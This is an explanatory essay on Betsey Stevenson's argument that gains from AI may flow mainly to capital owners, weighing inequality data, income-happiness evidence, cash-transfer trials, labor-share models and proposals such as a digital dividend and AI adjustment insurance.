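# Betsey Stevenson on who should receive the gains if AI makes society richer

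## What does Stevenson argue, and why does it matter who gets the gains?

Betsey Stevenson is a labor economist at the University of Michigan and a former economic adviser to President Obama. Much of her research is about the link between income and happiness, and since 2017 she has also written about how artificial intelligence may affect people's incomes and work. She thinks AI will probably make society richer overall, but she worries that the extra income will go mainly to the owners of the technology and that governments will not move enough of it to everyone else.

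She presented the argument at a September 2017 conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organization, and published it as a short book chapter in 2019. In a second chapter, from 2025, she considers whether large income gains from AI would make people happier. She also published a policy essay in the Digitalist Papers series in December 2025.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Capital means machines, software, buildings and other assets that earn income for their owners, including AI systems. The labor share is the fraction of national income that people receive for working; the rest goes to the owners of capital. A transfer is a government payment other than a wage, such as a pension or a child allowance. If AI pushed the labor share down far enough, households that own little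 capital would need transfers or more capital to keep up with a growing economy.

### "Could" and "would"

Stevenson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Income, Employment, and Meaning*, begins by arguing that AI raises productivity, the amount an economy produces per hour of work, and that higher productivity raises total income. Few economists dispute this. Some people lose, however, because machines take over tasks that used to earn them a wage. Suppose automation adds $50 billion to some people's incomes and takes $20 billion from others'. The winners could pay the losers $20 billion and keep $30 billion. With that payment, automation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Without it, total income still grows by $30 billion, but the losers are $20 billion poorer.

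Stevenson relies on a poll for her claim that the gains will be large enough. In September 2017 the IGM Forum at the University of Chicago's business school asked its panel of economists from leading American universities whether robots and AI were likely to create benefits in advanced countries large enough that they could be used to compensate substantially harmed workers for their lost wages. By Stevenson's count, the panel had forty-one economists. None disagreed, 10% were uncertain, and the most common answer was "agree" rather than "strongly agree."

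The vote-by-vote record in the Kent Clark Center's *Robots and Artificial Intelligence* lists 42 names. Thirty-three agreed or strongly agreed, four were uncertain, one had no opinion and four did not answer. About a third of those who agreed commented on the difference between whether the losers could be compensated and whether they would be. Angus Deaton of Princeton, who strongly agreed with the highest possible confidence, wrote: "Not that they will." David Autor of MIT thought that the losers "almost surely won't be compensated." Anil Kashyap of Chicago was also skeptical and pointed to the American program for workers who lose their jobs to trade. Abhijit Banerjee of MIT, who was uncertain, explained that a job matters even when it makes no difference to earnings, so not every uncertain vote reflected doubt about the size of the gains.

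The poll is good evidence of what prominent economists believed in 2017, but weaker evidence about AGI, which the statement did not mention. It also covers only lost wages. Robert Shimer of Chicago said that compensating displaced workers would further reduce their employment, an effect the simple arithmetic does not include.

Stevenson takes it as more or less settled that AI could make people better off and asks whether it would. Economics predicts the gains, she writes, while social and political structures help determine who receives them. Much of the skepticism she describes comes from distrust of the political process in a world where capital generates most income. Sharing the gains would be harder in that world because wages pass a good deal of economic growth on to ordinary households without legislation, while transfers need a majority to approve them and a later majority can cut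 them. Stevenson does not regard redistribution as hopeless, since she credits pensions and support for children with helping to make the long fall in working hours a benefit, but she thinks the recent American record is poor.

### The record since 1980

As evidence, Stevenson notes that the share of US income going to the top 1% rose from around 10% in 1980 to nearly 20%, while the share going to the bottom half fell from 20% to 12%. This doesn't necessarily mean that the bottom half's income fell. If average income rose by two-thirds over the period, the bottom half's income per person would have stayed the same, because a 12% share would be worth as much per person as a 20% share was in 1980. She concludes that the United States is failing to redistribute the gains from technological advances.

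She took the numbers from the World Wealth and Income Database, a project that Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman help to lead. Other economists dispute estimates of this kind. Auten and Splinter (2024), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, also used tax data but found that top income shares are lower and have risen less since 1980. Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026) defended their estimates in a reply, *Income Inequality in the United States*. The table gives both teams' figures for the top 1%, from Brookings' primer on the debate, *Measuring income inequality*.

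| Top 1% share of US national income | 1960 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Piketty and colleagues, before taxes and transfers | 13% | 19% |
| Piketty and colleagues, after taxes and transfers | 9% | 15% |
| Auten and Splinter, before taxes and transfers | 10% | 14% |
| Auten and Splinter, after taxes and transfers | 8% | 9% |

Both teams start from the same tax returns but disagree about who receives the income that doesn't appear on them. Their largest disagreement about income before tax concerns partnerships, businesses whose profits pass straight to their owners' tax returns. Tax law lets partnerships write off equipment and other assets faster than the assets lose value, so their taxable profit understates their true profit. Piketty and colleagues put the difference at $411 billion in 2019, or 2.2% of national income, and assign it to people who report partnership income. They say Auten and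 Splinter assign most of it to sole proprietors, who run a business alone and are much less rich. The choice matters because the top 1% earns 60% to 70% of partnership income but only about 15% of sole proprietors' income. Eight such disagreements explain about three-quarters of the gap between the two teams' estimates.

Piketty and his colleagues are a party to the dispute. The Brookings primer comes from outside it and finds some fault on both sides. Its authors' own work with survey data fits the Piketty team's treatment of untaxed business income better, but they think the team goes too far in assigning the benefits of public spending in proportion to income, since education in particular reaches people more equally than that. They conclude that inequality did rise, though how much remains unsettled. An official estimate, from the Congressional Budget Office, also falls in the middle.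 For 2014, Auten and Splinter (2019), in *Top 1 Percent Income Shares*, list a top 1% share of 21.5% from Piketty and Saez, 16.7% from the Congressional Budget Office and 13.1% from their own analysis. Even Auten and Splinter report in a later paper, whose abstract appears in Unassuming Economist's *Income Inequality in the United States*, that the top 1% share rose by another percentage point between 2019 and 2022, both before and after tax.

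The distinction between could and would holds whichever team is right, but the dispute affects Stevenson's claim of political failure. For that claim, the rows after taxes and transfers matter most. In the Piketty team's figures, government lowered the top 1% share by four points in both 1960 and 2019, so it did nothing extra to offset a six-point rise. In Auten and Splinter's figures, the reduction grew from two points to five and cancelled most of the rise. If Auten and Splinter are right, American politics did respond to growing inequality, and Stevenson's pessimism loses much of its historical support. Her own numbers cannot settle the dispute, because "nearly 20%" matches the Piketty series before taxes and transfers, which does not show how much government redistributed. Neither series separates technology from other causes of inequality, such as trade or the decline of unions.

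Even a reassuring answer about the past would be a limited guide to the future. Both series cover a period when most households lived on wages, and taxes and transfers had to make only small adjustments to the distribution. If the labor share fell sharply, taxes and transfers would have to redistribute far more.

### What an extra dollar adds

Stevenson's 2025 chapter, *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, contains a reason to care how the gains are split even if nobody ends up poorer. She compares countries' average life satisfaction with their income per person. The Gallup World Poll, an international survey, measured life satisfaction on a ten-point scale between 2019 and 2021, and the income data are the World Bank's figures for GDP per person in 2020. The correlation is roughly 0.8, where 1 would mean that every country sat exactly on a rising line.

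That line is straight only if income is plotted on a logarithmic scale, so that satisfaction = *a* + *b* × ln(income), where *a* and *b* are constants. Equal percentage increases in income then add equal satisfaction, so going from $20,000 to $40,000 adds as much as going from $200,000 to $400,000. An extra dollar adds *b* divided by income, so it adds ten times as much satisfaction for a household on $20,000 as for one on $200,000. Stevenson finds similar slopes among households within each of the world's 25 largest countries, and no clear income level at which the gains stop.

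Suppose a society has only those two households, and AI doubles its total income from $220,000 to $440,000. The result depends heavily on who receives the extra $220,000.

| Who receives the increase | Poorer household | Richer household | Average gain in log income |
|---|---|---|---|
| The richer household takes everything | $20,000 | $420,000 | 0.37 |
| Both incomes double | $40,000 | $400,000 | 0.69 |
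| The two split the increase equally | $130,000 | $310,000 | 1.16 |

Average income is $220,000 in every row, so GDP per person would look the same in all three societies. Yet the equal split yields about three times as much average satisfaction as the first row. It would still have the advantage if splitting the increase equally destroyed five-sixths of it. Each household would still gain about $18,500, and the average gain in log income would be about 0.37.

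This is a utilitarian argument, as Stevenson says. It adds up satisfaction across people and assumes that a point on the scale means the same for everyone. It does not depend on people disliking inequality as such.

She also uses it to explain why fewer Americans call themselves "very happy" and more say they are "not too happy" than in the early 1990s, as a share of the population, even though incomes have grown. Stevenson suggests that this may be partly because the income gains went disproportionately to the top. That could explain why happiness grew slowly, but it cannot easily explain a fall, because even the most lopsided split in the table raises average happiness. Something else must have pulled happiness down, and Stevenson points to growing loneliness. Americans spent an average of 60 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and only 20 minutes in 2020.

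### Does giving people money make them happier?

A correlation between income and satisfaction across countries does not show that giving someone money will make them more satisfied. Richer countries also tend to have cleaner water, better medical care and greater freedom, as Stevenson notes, and a cash payment buys only some of these.

In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, the economist Ioana Marinescu accepts that life satisfaction and income go together across countries, but doubts that income reliably predicts life satisfaction. Women's life satisfaction declined over several decades while their economic outcomes improved, perhaps because new norms required them to succeed both at work and at home. She thinks the safety net and new policies can replace income that workers lose to AI, especially if productivity grows quickly. But she warns that more income does not necessarily increase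 well-being in the long run, citing a randomized trial of a guaranteed income.

In that trial, Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (*Does Income Affect Health?*, 2024) followed 3,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. Of these, 1,000 were chosen at random to receive $1,000 a month, with no conditions, from November 2020 to October 2023. The other 2,000 received $50 a month. Because the larger payments were assigned at random, a lasting difference between the groups would be good evidence that the money caused it.

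Stress fell and food security improved greatly in the first year, but these gains then disappeared. Miller and colleagues found no gain in physical health in either surveys or blood tests. Over the whole period, they could rule out all but a tiny improvement in mental health, at most 0.028 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average). Recipients did use more hospital and dental care.

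These results concern health, so they support Marinescu's point only indirectly. The January 2026 revision of *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same trial, gives more direct evidence. It reports on life satisfaction, satisfaction with particular parts of life, and the balance of good and bad feelings. All of these rose in the first year. By the second year the effects were smaller and no longer statistically significant, and by the end the estimates were slightly negative, though not distinguishable from zero. The payments equaled about 40% of the average household's income at the start, a gain of 0.34 in log income, close to the first row of the table. Stevenson's formula would therefore predict a lasting rise, but the trial did not find one.

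The trial also bears on Shimer's warning about employment. For every dollar of transfer, household income from other sources fell by about 28 cents, mostly because people worked less. This loss matters, but it is small compared with the five-sixths loss in the example above. The estimate also excludes any harm from the taxes that would fund a national program.

Eva Vivalt thinks a strong candidate to explain the fading is adaptation, in which people get used to a higher income and return to their earlier level of satisfaction. But in a post titled *escaping hedonic adaptation is hard*, she stresses other possible explanations. Recipients may have been disappointed that the money did not change their lives more. Incomes rose in both groups, which made the payment a smaller boost each year, and the first year overlapped with the worst of the pandemic. Well-being scores may also miss some benefits.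 OpenResearch's *Unconditional Cash Transfers Lead to Clear Improvements in Parenting Quality* describes a later finding from the trial that parents who received the money spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely.

A German trial had very different results. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, compared 107 people who received €1,200 a month for three years with 1,580 who did not. Life satisfaction rose by 0.43 standard deviations and sense of purpose by 0.25. They added in a March 2026 update that about nine-tenths of the overall improvement in mental health and well-being persisted after the payments ended, averaged across surveys 6 and 18 months later. Everyone in the German trial lived alone at the start and controlled the whole payment, whereas the American payments went to households of about three people.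 The German payments therefore raised household income by more, between 46% and 110%. Germany's health insurance and safety net may have helped too.

Bohmann and colleagues also point out that the American participants were poorer than the German ones. The logarithmic argument, which relies on diminishing returns, would therefore predict a larger effect in the United States, but the effect was larger in Germany. The comparison is loose because both the countries and the programs differed, and the German treatment group was small. Still, it suggests that control over the money and the surrounding public services can matter as much as how poor the recipient is.

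Stevenson's case for sharing the gains depends on an extra dollar doing more for a poor person than for a rich one. Neither trial made that comparison, because neither gave money to rich people. Both also ran for only three years, while the gains from AI could be permanent and reach a whole society. A poorer household probably does get more from an extra dollar, but how much more is less certain. The figures in the table are changes in log income, so they don't predict how much happier people would become.

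Stevenson treats meaning as a separate problem and concludes that income alone does very little to give people a purpose. She bases this on Gallup surveys, in which people in poorer countries are more likely than people in richer ones to say that their lives have an important purpose. In the German trial, however, people's sense of purpose did rise.

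## Would people still live mainly on wages?

In her 2019 chapter, Stevenson expected people to keep finding work, although some would struggle to move from their old jobs to new ones. By 2025 she was also considering a world in which machines could replace every human skill.

The earlier view rests partly on economists' answers to two other IGM Forum questions. Stevenson reports that in February 2014, 76% of them agreed that automation had not historically reduced employment in the United States. Weighting the answers by confidence raised the figure to 88%, with 4% disagreeing. In September 2017 the Forum asked whether robots and AI would probably cause a large rise in long-term unemployment in advanced countries if labor market institutions and job training stayed the same; 44% agreed, 26% disagreed and 31% were uncertain.

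Stevenson thinks the 2014 answers were about the long run and the 2017 answers about the short run, so she sees no contradiction between them and no sign that economists think AI differs from earlier technologies. New jobs appear in the long run because people grow richer, learn new skills and find new uses for human abilities, but in the short run some workers find that employers no longer want their skills.

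That reading is plausible, but the poll cannot confirm it because the 2017 statement gave no time horizon. The condition about institutions and training allows another explanation, since an economist who expected governments to improve job training could agree with the statement and still not expect long-term unemployment to rise.

The short run can also last for the rest of someone's career. Schools can prepare children for an economy full of robots, but Stevenson thinks preparing people halfway through their working lives is much harder. They resist starting over and resent progress that lowers their standing. She expects lost income to be easier to replace than lost status.

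### Paid work has already shrunk

Stevenson is optimistic about jobs, but she does not necessarily expect people to work as much as they do now. Annual working hours have fallen since 1970 in France, Germany and Japan, and by less in the United States and Britain. The decline over a longer period is much larger. In Fortune's *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok calculates that working hours fell from nearly 3,000 a year in 1870 to about 1,800 today, without a matching rise in unemployment.

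Young and old people in rich countries also work less than they used to, and hardly anyone regards this as a problem. These countries have almost eliminated child labor, and people between 15 and 25 work less because they study for longer. In most of these countries, older people came to retire earlier even as they lived longer.

Other people had to help support children and retired people who no longer worked. Parents support their children, and governments help with child allowances, tax credits and health care. Savings can cover part of a retirement, but Stevenson points out that public pensions also let retired people share in growth that happens after they stop working. In her 2025 chapter, she writes that as American farms needed fewer workers in the early 20th century, families could keep their children in high school, partly because the income gains from higher productivity were widespread.

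Counting only paid hours exaggerates how much work has fallen. When Stevenson counts childcare and housework, men work more hours than they did in the 1960s. Many women moved from unpaid work at home into paid jobs, so official statistics began to count work they had previously missed.

The history supports her view that a society can work less and be better off. It is less reassuring about a world without wages, because working-age adults earned most of the money that supported the young and the old. If their wages collapsed, the money would have to come from the owners of capital.

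### When does a machine replace a worker?

The steam engine made physical strength less valuable but thinking more valuable, so workers had something else to sell. In the 2025 chapter, Stevenson writes that the fear about AGI is that it could replace human skills altogether instead of changing which ones pay. She also describes a milder version, in which people still work but labor's share of income falls. She presents both as concerns, not forecasts.

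Even a machine that can do everything will not necessarily take every job. In a December 2025 keynote, quoted in the Ford School's *Stevenson* (2026), Stevenson said the important question is whether AI can do a task "cheaper than the human is willing to do it for." She thinks people spend too much time asking whether AI can do the task at all.

Suppose a bookkeeper would accept no less than $20 an hour. If AI costs $30 to do the same work, she keeps her job. If the cost drops to $22, she can still keep it, but for no more than $22 an hour. At $15, AI replaces her. Her pay may therefore fall long before her job disappears, and employment figures alone would not show the loss. The lowest wage she will accept also depends on her other income. A generous transfer could lead her to turn down work at $22, which would make replacement more likely but also leave her less dependent on the job.

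### The Engels' pause

Stevenson's main historical warning is the Engels' pause, the economic historian Robert Allen's name for a period of the Industrial Revolution when British output grew but wages barely did. The name refers to Friedrich Engels, who described how English workers were living in the 1840s. According to Allen's figures, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels' Pause?* (2019), output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while wages adjusted for prices rose by only 12%. If wages had kept up with output per worker, they would have been about 30% higher by 1840.

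An earlier working paper by Allen, *Capital accumulation, technological change, and the distribution of income*, concentrates on the worst decades, from 1800 to 1840, when GDP per worker rose by 37%, real wages stagnated and the rate of profit doubled. Profits took a larger share of national income at the expense of both workers and landowners. From the middle of the century, wages grew in line with productivity.

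Stevenson dates the pause from 1760 to 1840, which is longer than Allen's evidence supports. The data in *Engels' Pause*, the 2009 article she cites, begin in 1760, but Allen places the wage stagnation in the first half of the 19th century. Her own heading for the episode, "A Half Century of Harm," is closer to his dates. The correction only slightly weakens her argument that a typical person born as the new technology took off finished working before it brought any benefit, because forty years of stagnant wages would still take up most of a working life.

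The size of the pause is also in dispute. Allen (2009) notes in *Engels' pause* that Gregory Clark has challenged the wage series Allen uses. Clark estimates faster wage growth and slower output growth, which narrows the gap between them.

Nicholas Crafts accepts that real wages grew more slowly than output but doubts that capital took the difference. ITIF (2020), an American technology think tank, reports his figures for 1770 to 1820, when wages rose by 12% and GDP per worker by only 16%. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, adjusts wages for prices in two ways. Wages roughly kept up with productivity when measured against the prices of what workers produced, but not when measured against the prices of what they bought. Workers could therefore keep roughly the same share of national income while their wages bought less than the growth in output would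 suggest. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, concludes that the period does not provide a historical example of labor-saving technology badly damaging the labor share.

If Crafts is right, Britain still shows that decades can pass before growth does much for ordinary workers, but it is a poor example of gains going to capital first. Stevenson uses it as evidence for both claims, but she also has a separate reason to expect owners to gain early from AI. Companies can copy a model at almost no cost, so a few of them may capture much of the value. The later recovery of British wages offers little reassurance, because it happened in an economy that still needed human workers, and AGI could do the new jobs as well as the old ones.

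### Wages without a labor share

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo of Yale models what would happen to wages in that case. He assumes that AI can do any kind of work with enough computing power, including physical work through machines, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing without limit. Restrepo has sat on an economic advisory council for Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, since May 2025.

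Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Producing energy and delivering goods are likely examples. Other work is supplementary: people value it, but the economy can grow without more of it. Hospitality and the arts may be examples. If people alone did some of the bottleneck work, it would hold back the rest of the economy as computing expanded. The economy therefore ends up using AI for all bottleneck work, although people may do some of it too.

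From then on, a worker is worth the computing power she saves. In the simplest version, where all work is a bottleneck,

output = *A* × (*Q* + *H*).

*Q* is the amount of computing power, *H* is the amount needed to reproduce everything that people do, and *A* is the output from one more unit of computing. If reproducing an hour of someone's work takes 10 units, and each unit could produce $3 of output elsewhere, the hourly wage is $30. No employer would pay more, because computing would be cheaper. Competition between employers keeps the wage from settling lower, because hiring the person frees $30 worth of computing for other uses. People in supplementary jobs that AI has not taken over earn less than this limit, because employers would otherwise automate those jobs.

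The labor share is *H* divided by *Q* + *H*. The table shows what happens if all human work is worth 100 units of computing and each unit produces $1.

| Computing power | Total output | Total wages | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 | $100 | 50% |
| 900 | $1,000 | $100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $10,000 | $100 | 1% |

Nobody's wage falls in this example, but workers get nothing from the growth. Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. Workers could in principle work together to produce things in the old way and earn their old wages, so a competitive economy must pay them at least as much in total to do something else.

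This argument works only if labor and computing are the only scarce resources. If data centers also bid for land and energy, workers who went off on their own might not be able to afford enough of either. Restrepo thinks this danger is limited because AI would help expand the supply of both. The guarantee also applies to workers as a group, not to each person. If computing power is the main constraint, automation spreads gradually and workers have time to move to other work. But if computing is plentiful and progress depends on new algorithms, a whole occupation can lose much of its pay at once. This is the kind of short-run disruption Stevenson described, but the long run in this model is much worse for labor than the one she described in 2019.

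The wage limit in Restrepo's model can rise over time. In a second version, AI also does scientific research, and the new knowledge makes every unit of computing more productive. His equations then imply that production workers' wages keep rising, but more slowly than output, so labor's share of income still falls toward zero.

How seriously to take the zero depends on the assumptions behind it. Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, describes two ways to reach it and considers both extreme. Either machines can replace people perfectly in every task, or capital keeps growing faster than labor forever. The second requires investment to stay profitable enough that people keep saving, however much capital they already have. Restrepo does not derive this and instead assumes that computing power keeps growing.

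He also assumes that enough computing can make up for a missing human touch, for example with an AI therapist that is always available. In 2019 Stevenson thought a robot might care for a bedridden person but was unlikely to give the same joy as human company. If many people will pay for a human simply because she is human, no amount of computing can replace her, and the limit on her wage disappears. Care work could then support a lasting labor share, though Stevenson does not estimate how large it would be.

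### A smaller share of a larger economy

A falling labor share does not have to mean falling labor income. Labor income is GDP multiplied by the labor share, so fast growth can make up for a smaller share. Tabarrok made this argument in a September 2026 Marginal Revolution post about his latest paper, *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*

Tabarrok starts from a labor share of 60% and assumes that GDP per person would grow by 2% a year without AI. If GDP per person is 100 today, it reaches about 122 after ten years, of which workers receive 73. With AI and a growth rate of *g*, workers receive the same 73 if their share is

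60% × (1.02 / (1 + *g*))¹⁰.

| Annual growth | GDP per person after ten years | Labor share that gives workers 73 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 122 | 60% |
| 3% | 134 | 54% |
| 5% | 163 | 45% |
| 10% | 259 | 28% |

He applies this to three views of AI. Pessimists about its economic effects expect growth of 2.1% and a labor share of 56.6%, so workers would need a transfer of 2.7% of GDP to keep up with where they would be without AI. He is more optimistic and expects growth of 4.1% and a labor share of 51.4%, in which case workers would need no transfer. In the most dramatic case, growth reaches 10% and the labor share drops to 22.9%, but the transfer needed is still only 5.3% of GDP.

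The calculation is correct, but it shows only what would keep workers as a group from losing, while Stevenson asks who should receive the gains. In the last row of the table, workers receive exactly what they would have had without AI, and all of the extra income goes to capital owners, whose income reaches 186 instead of 49. Stevenson's argument about diminishing returns implies that this distribution would waste much of the possible gain in well-being.

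The average also doesn't show what happens to individual workers, as Tabarrok acknowledges. Suppose five people would each have earned $73,000 without AI. If two of them earn $140,000 and the other three earn about $28,000, total labor income is the same, but the three have lost more than half their pay. Economists count a star programmer's salary as labor income just like a cashier's, so total labor income can stay high even if many people can no longer live on their wages.

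Growth and the labor share also depend on each other, and a large fall in the share may not come with fast growth. On Allen's figures, British output per worker grew by only about 0.6% a year during the Engels' pause. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), who work at the Anthropic Institute, model the US economy from 2026 to 2030. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year.

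Average wages rise in all three of Jones and colleagues' main scenarios, but this depends on an assumption that The State of AI links to the continued building of data centers. When they halve the assumed value, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21.3% higher than it would be without AI, and the average wage is 9.2% lower. In another run, with scarce capital, GDP rises by 7.2%, but compensating workers in cognitive jobs for their losses would take 84% of the gain. These are modeled scenarios, not measurements of what AI has done so far.

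### What has happened so far

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the US labor share in nonfarm businesses at a preliminary 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Real hourly pay still rose 1.0% over the year, while output per hour rose 2.1%. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a lower number because it uses the Commerce Department's figures for pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income.

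AI cannot have caused most of this decline. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in a November speech that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, argued in mid-2026 that the share, if measured correctly, had not declined since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. One of his corrections is for customs duties, which have risen sharply. Businesses pay them to the government, so neither workers nor owners receive the money.

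There is little sign of mass replacement in employment either. In February, investingLive reported, Barr saw little evidence that AI was driving up unemployment. In a paper quoted in IP Carrier's *Maybe AI is Not Such a Big Job Killer* (2026), Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl find that the existing evidence is more consistent with AI making workers more productive than with AI replacing them on a large scale. They think training makes sense if AI mostly helps workers, but if AI replaced most of them, training would be largely futile and governments would need another way to distribute income.

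## How would she share the gains?

In her two book chapters, Stevenson explains why society should share the gains from AI, but not how. In the 2019 chapter, she sets out goals and praises public spending on children and retired people, but does not design a new transfer. In the 2025 chapter, she writes that waiting to see what happens is itself a choice that leads to wider gaps, but she does not propose a tax there either.

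Stevenson became more specific in December 2025, when she gave a keynote at the University of Michigan on the 10th and published a policy essay the next day in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025). The university's Ford School of public policy summarizes two proposals. One would lower taxes on work and raise taxes on capital investments such as AI. The other is a digital dividend, a regular payment to the public funded by taxes on data use and on the rents of highly profitable digital and AI firms. In a Pushkin podcast interview, *Finding Meaning (and Money) in the AI Age*, she also argued for taxing AI firms and paying the public.

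### Taxing work less and AI more

The bookkeeper in the earlier example would accept no less than $20 an hour. If taxes on her work add $5, an employer has to pay $25 in all. Software that does the job for $22 would then replace her, even though it costs more than she needs to be paid. If the government removed the tax, she would cost $20 and keep her job.

Raising the tax on AI is riskier. If the software costs $15, a $6 tax would also save the worker's job, but $20 of her time would then go to work the software could do for $15, leaving less to share.

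Lower taxes on work would also leave a large gap in the budget. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) estimate in *The future of tax policy* that taxes on labor provide about three-quarters of federal tax revenue. Cutting those taxes by a tenth would therefore reduce federal tax revenue by about 7.5%, unless people worked and earned more as a result. New taxes on AI would have to fill that gap before they could pay for a dividend. A tax cut on wages also does nothing for people without wages, so the two proposals help different people and compete for the same money.

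### Who would pay the dividend, and how much would people get?

The two taxes behind the dividend would probably fall on different people. A tax on rents would fall mainly on shareholders, because a company that already charges its most profitable price has no reason to change it when the government takes a share of the profit. A tax on data use would raise the cost of each use, and companies would pass some of that cost on to their customers.

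Stevenson wants to move money toward the bottom and middle of the income distribution. An equal payment to everyone can do this. Suppose a poorer household pays $1,000 in taxes to fund the payment, a richer one pays $10,000, and each receives $5,500. The poorer household gains $4,500 and the richer one loses $4,500. Stevenson's argument about log income implies that this raises average satisfaction, as long as the taxes do not shrink the economy too much.

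The Ford School's account of the plan does not give a tax rate, a revenue target or the size of the payment. It also leaves open whether children and noncitizens would qualify, and whether the government would pay out the money immediately or invest it first. What the dividend could do depends largely on these choices. The table shows how much revenue a payment to every US resident would require, before administrative costs.

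| Annual payment per resident | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|
| $290 | $100 billion |
| $1,702 (Alaska's dividend in 2024) | about $585 billion |
| $12,000 (the monthly $1,000 of the American trial) | about $4.1 trillion |

A 20% tax would raise $100 billion if rents totaled $500 billion. The dividend would then be about $1,160 a year for a family of four, a modest supplement that would not replace a lost wage.

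### Does the public have a claim on AI profits?

Stevenson gives two reasons why the money should go to everyone. People supply the data that AI systems learn from, so in her view they should get "a dividend from that shared resource." AI also builds on what she calls "centuries of public and private investment," and today's AI companies paid for only a small part of it.

The first reason does not easily justify an equal payment to Americans. A novelist whose books helped train a model contributed more than someone who rarely goes online, and much of the data came from people in other countries. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, two legal scholars who want AI firms to pay a tax in shares, accept some of this imprecision. They argue that public ownership would compensate both the creators whose work the firms used without permission and the wider public whose data the firms collected.

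Past public investment gives taxpayers as a group a better claim, but the same reasoning applies to drug companies and farmers, who also profit from publicly funded research. Stevenson doesn't need to prove that the public earned the money, because her argument from diminishing returns supports sharing large gains whoever produced them. That argument equally supports taxing rich people whose income doesn't come from AI.

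### The comparison with Alaska

Stevenson compares the dividend to the Alaska Permanent Fund, which gives the state's residents a yearly share of its oil wealth. Alaska's dividend for 2024 was $1,702, according to Bloomberg Law, and ImpactAlpha's *Give workers a stake in AI’s upside* gives a range of $1,000 to $3,000 a year. Alaska set up the fund in 1976 and made the first deposit, of $734,000, in 1977. By July 2026 the fund held $91 billion, Fortune (2026) reported, or roughly $123,000 for each of Alaska's approximately 740,000 residents. A national fund of the same size per person would need about $42 trillion.

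The fund is so large because Alaska saves oil money and invests it in shares, bonds, property and other assets around the world. The dividend comes from the investment earnings. Stevenson talks about taxing firms and returning the money to people, which could mean a different policy of paying it out straight away instead of investing it.

Suppose the government raises $100 billion a year from a tax. If it pays out the money at once, everyone gets $290 a year for as long as the tax lasts. If it puts the money in a fund that earns 4% a year after inflation and pays out only the earnings, the first payment is about $12 each. After 25 years, the fund holds $2.5 trillion and can pay everyone $290 a year without further tax. Saving would suit a slow change in the economy but would do little for someone who lost a job to AI next year.

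Oil also differs from data in who owns it. Alaska's constitution gives the fund at least a quarter of the royalties and lease payments that the state receives for its minerals, although Bloomberg Law describes the fund's source as a severance tax, which is a tax on extracting a resource. Alaska is charging for something it owns, but no American law makes the public a joint owner of the text, pictures and clicks that AI companies use. Alaska also has a good reason to save some of the proceeds for future generations, because it can sell a barrel of oil only once, while data can be used repeatedly.

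The fund's dividend is also still subject to politics. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut it roughly in half to help cover a budget shortfall, and the state supreme court upheld the cut in 2017. Legislators anywhere would be tempted to cut a dividend when their budget fell short.

### Marinescu's two-part plan

Ioana Marinescu also proposes a digital dividend, but she would combine it with insurance for workers who need to change jobs. She calls this AI Adjustment Insurance in *Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025). It would offer longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference if a worker takes a job that pays less. If wage insurance covered half the gap, someone who went from $30 an hour to $24 would receive $3 for each hour worked.

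She modeled it on Trade Adjustment Assistance, the American program for workers who lose their jobs to trade. In an interview on Empiricrafting, she says that wage insurance under that program helped people return to work sooner, and that their extra taxes repaid the subsidy. The program as a whole reached few of the workers it was meant for because Congress capped its funding. Wage insurance may also work less well for a large group than it did for a small one. Her interviewers, the economists Andrey Fradkin and Seth Benzell, point out that if millions of people received it, they would compete with one another for the same jobs.

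Officials would also have to decide which layoffs AI had caused. Marinescu suggests looking at whether the worker's occupation is highly exposed to AI and whether the employer has recently invested in it. She expects this approach to wrongly include some workers and wrongly exclude others. Stevenson's dividend avoids this problem because everyone gets it, but a newly unemployed bookkeeper would get no more than her neighbor who still has a job.

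The second part of Marinescu's plan is for a world where many jobs disappear for good. Much of the American safety net requires people to work or look for work, which makes little sense if there are no jobs. She would therefore start with a very small sales tax on digital companies, invest the revenue in a fund and pay the returns to everyone. If mass unemployment arrived, the government could raise the tax and extend it to the rest of the economy.

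Marinescu wants to set this up now because people do not yet know whether they will win or lose from AI. Once they know, the winners may refuse to pay. Society could compensate the losers but might not, and Marinescu addresses that problem more directly than Stevenson does. Her answer is only partial, since a future Congress could still refuse to turn a small tax into a large one.

Fradkin doubts that the country could afford a payment large enough to live on. If AI adds half a percentage point to annual growth, GDP after five years would be about 2.5% higher than without it. With GDP at roughly $90,000 per person, the entire gain would be about $2,250 per person a year, or less than $200 a month. Marinescu replies that if AI transforms productivity, a much larger payment will be affordable, and that her dividend would grow only as people needed it. Fradkin describes a more difficult case,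 where job losses come early and most of the growth comes later. Marinescu's adjustment insurance would matter most then, because it directs limited money to people who have lost their jobs.

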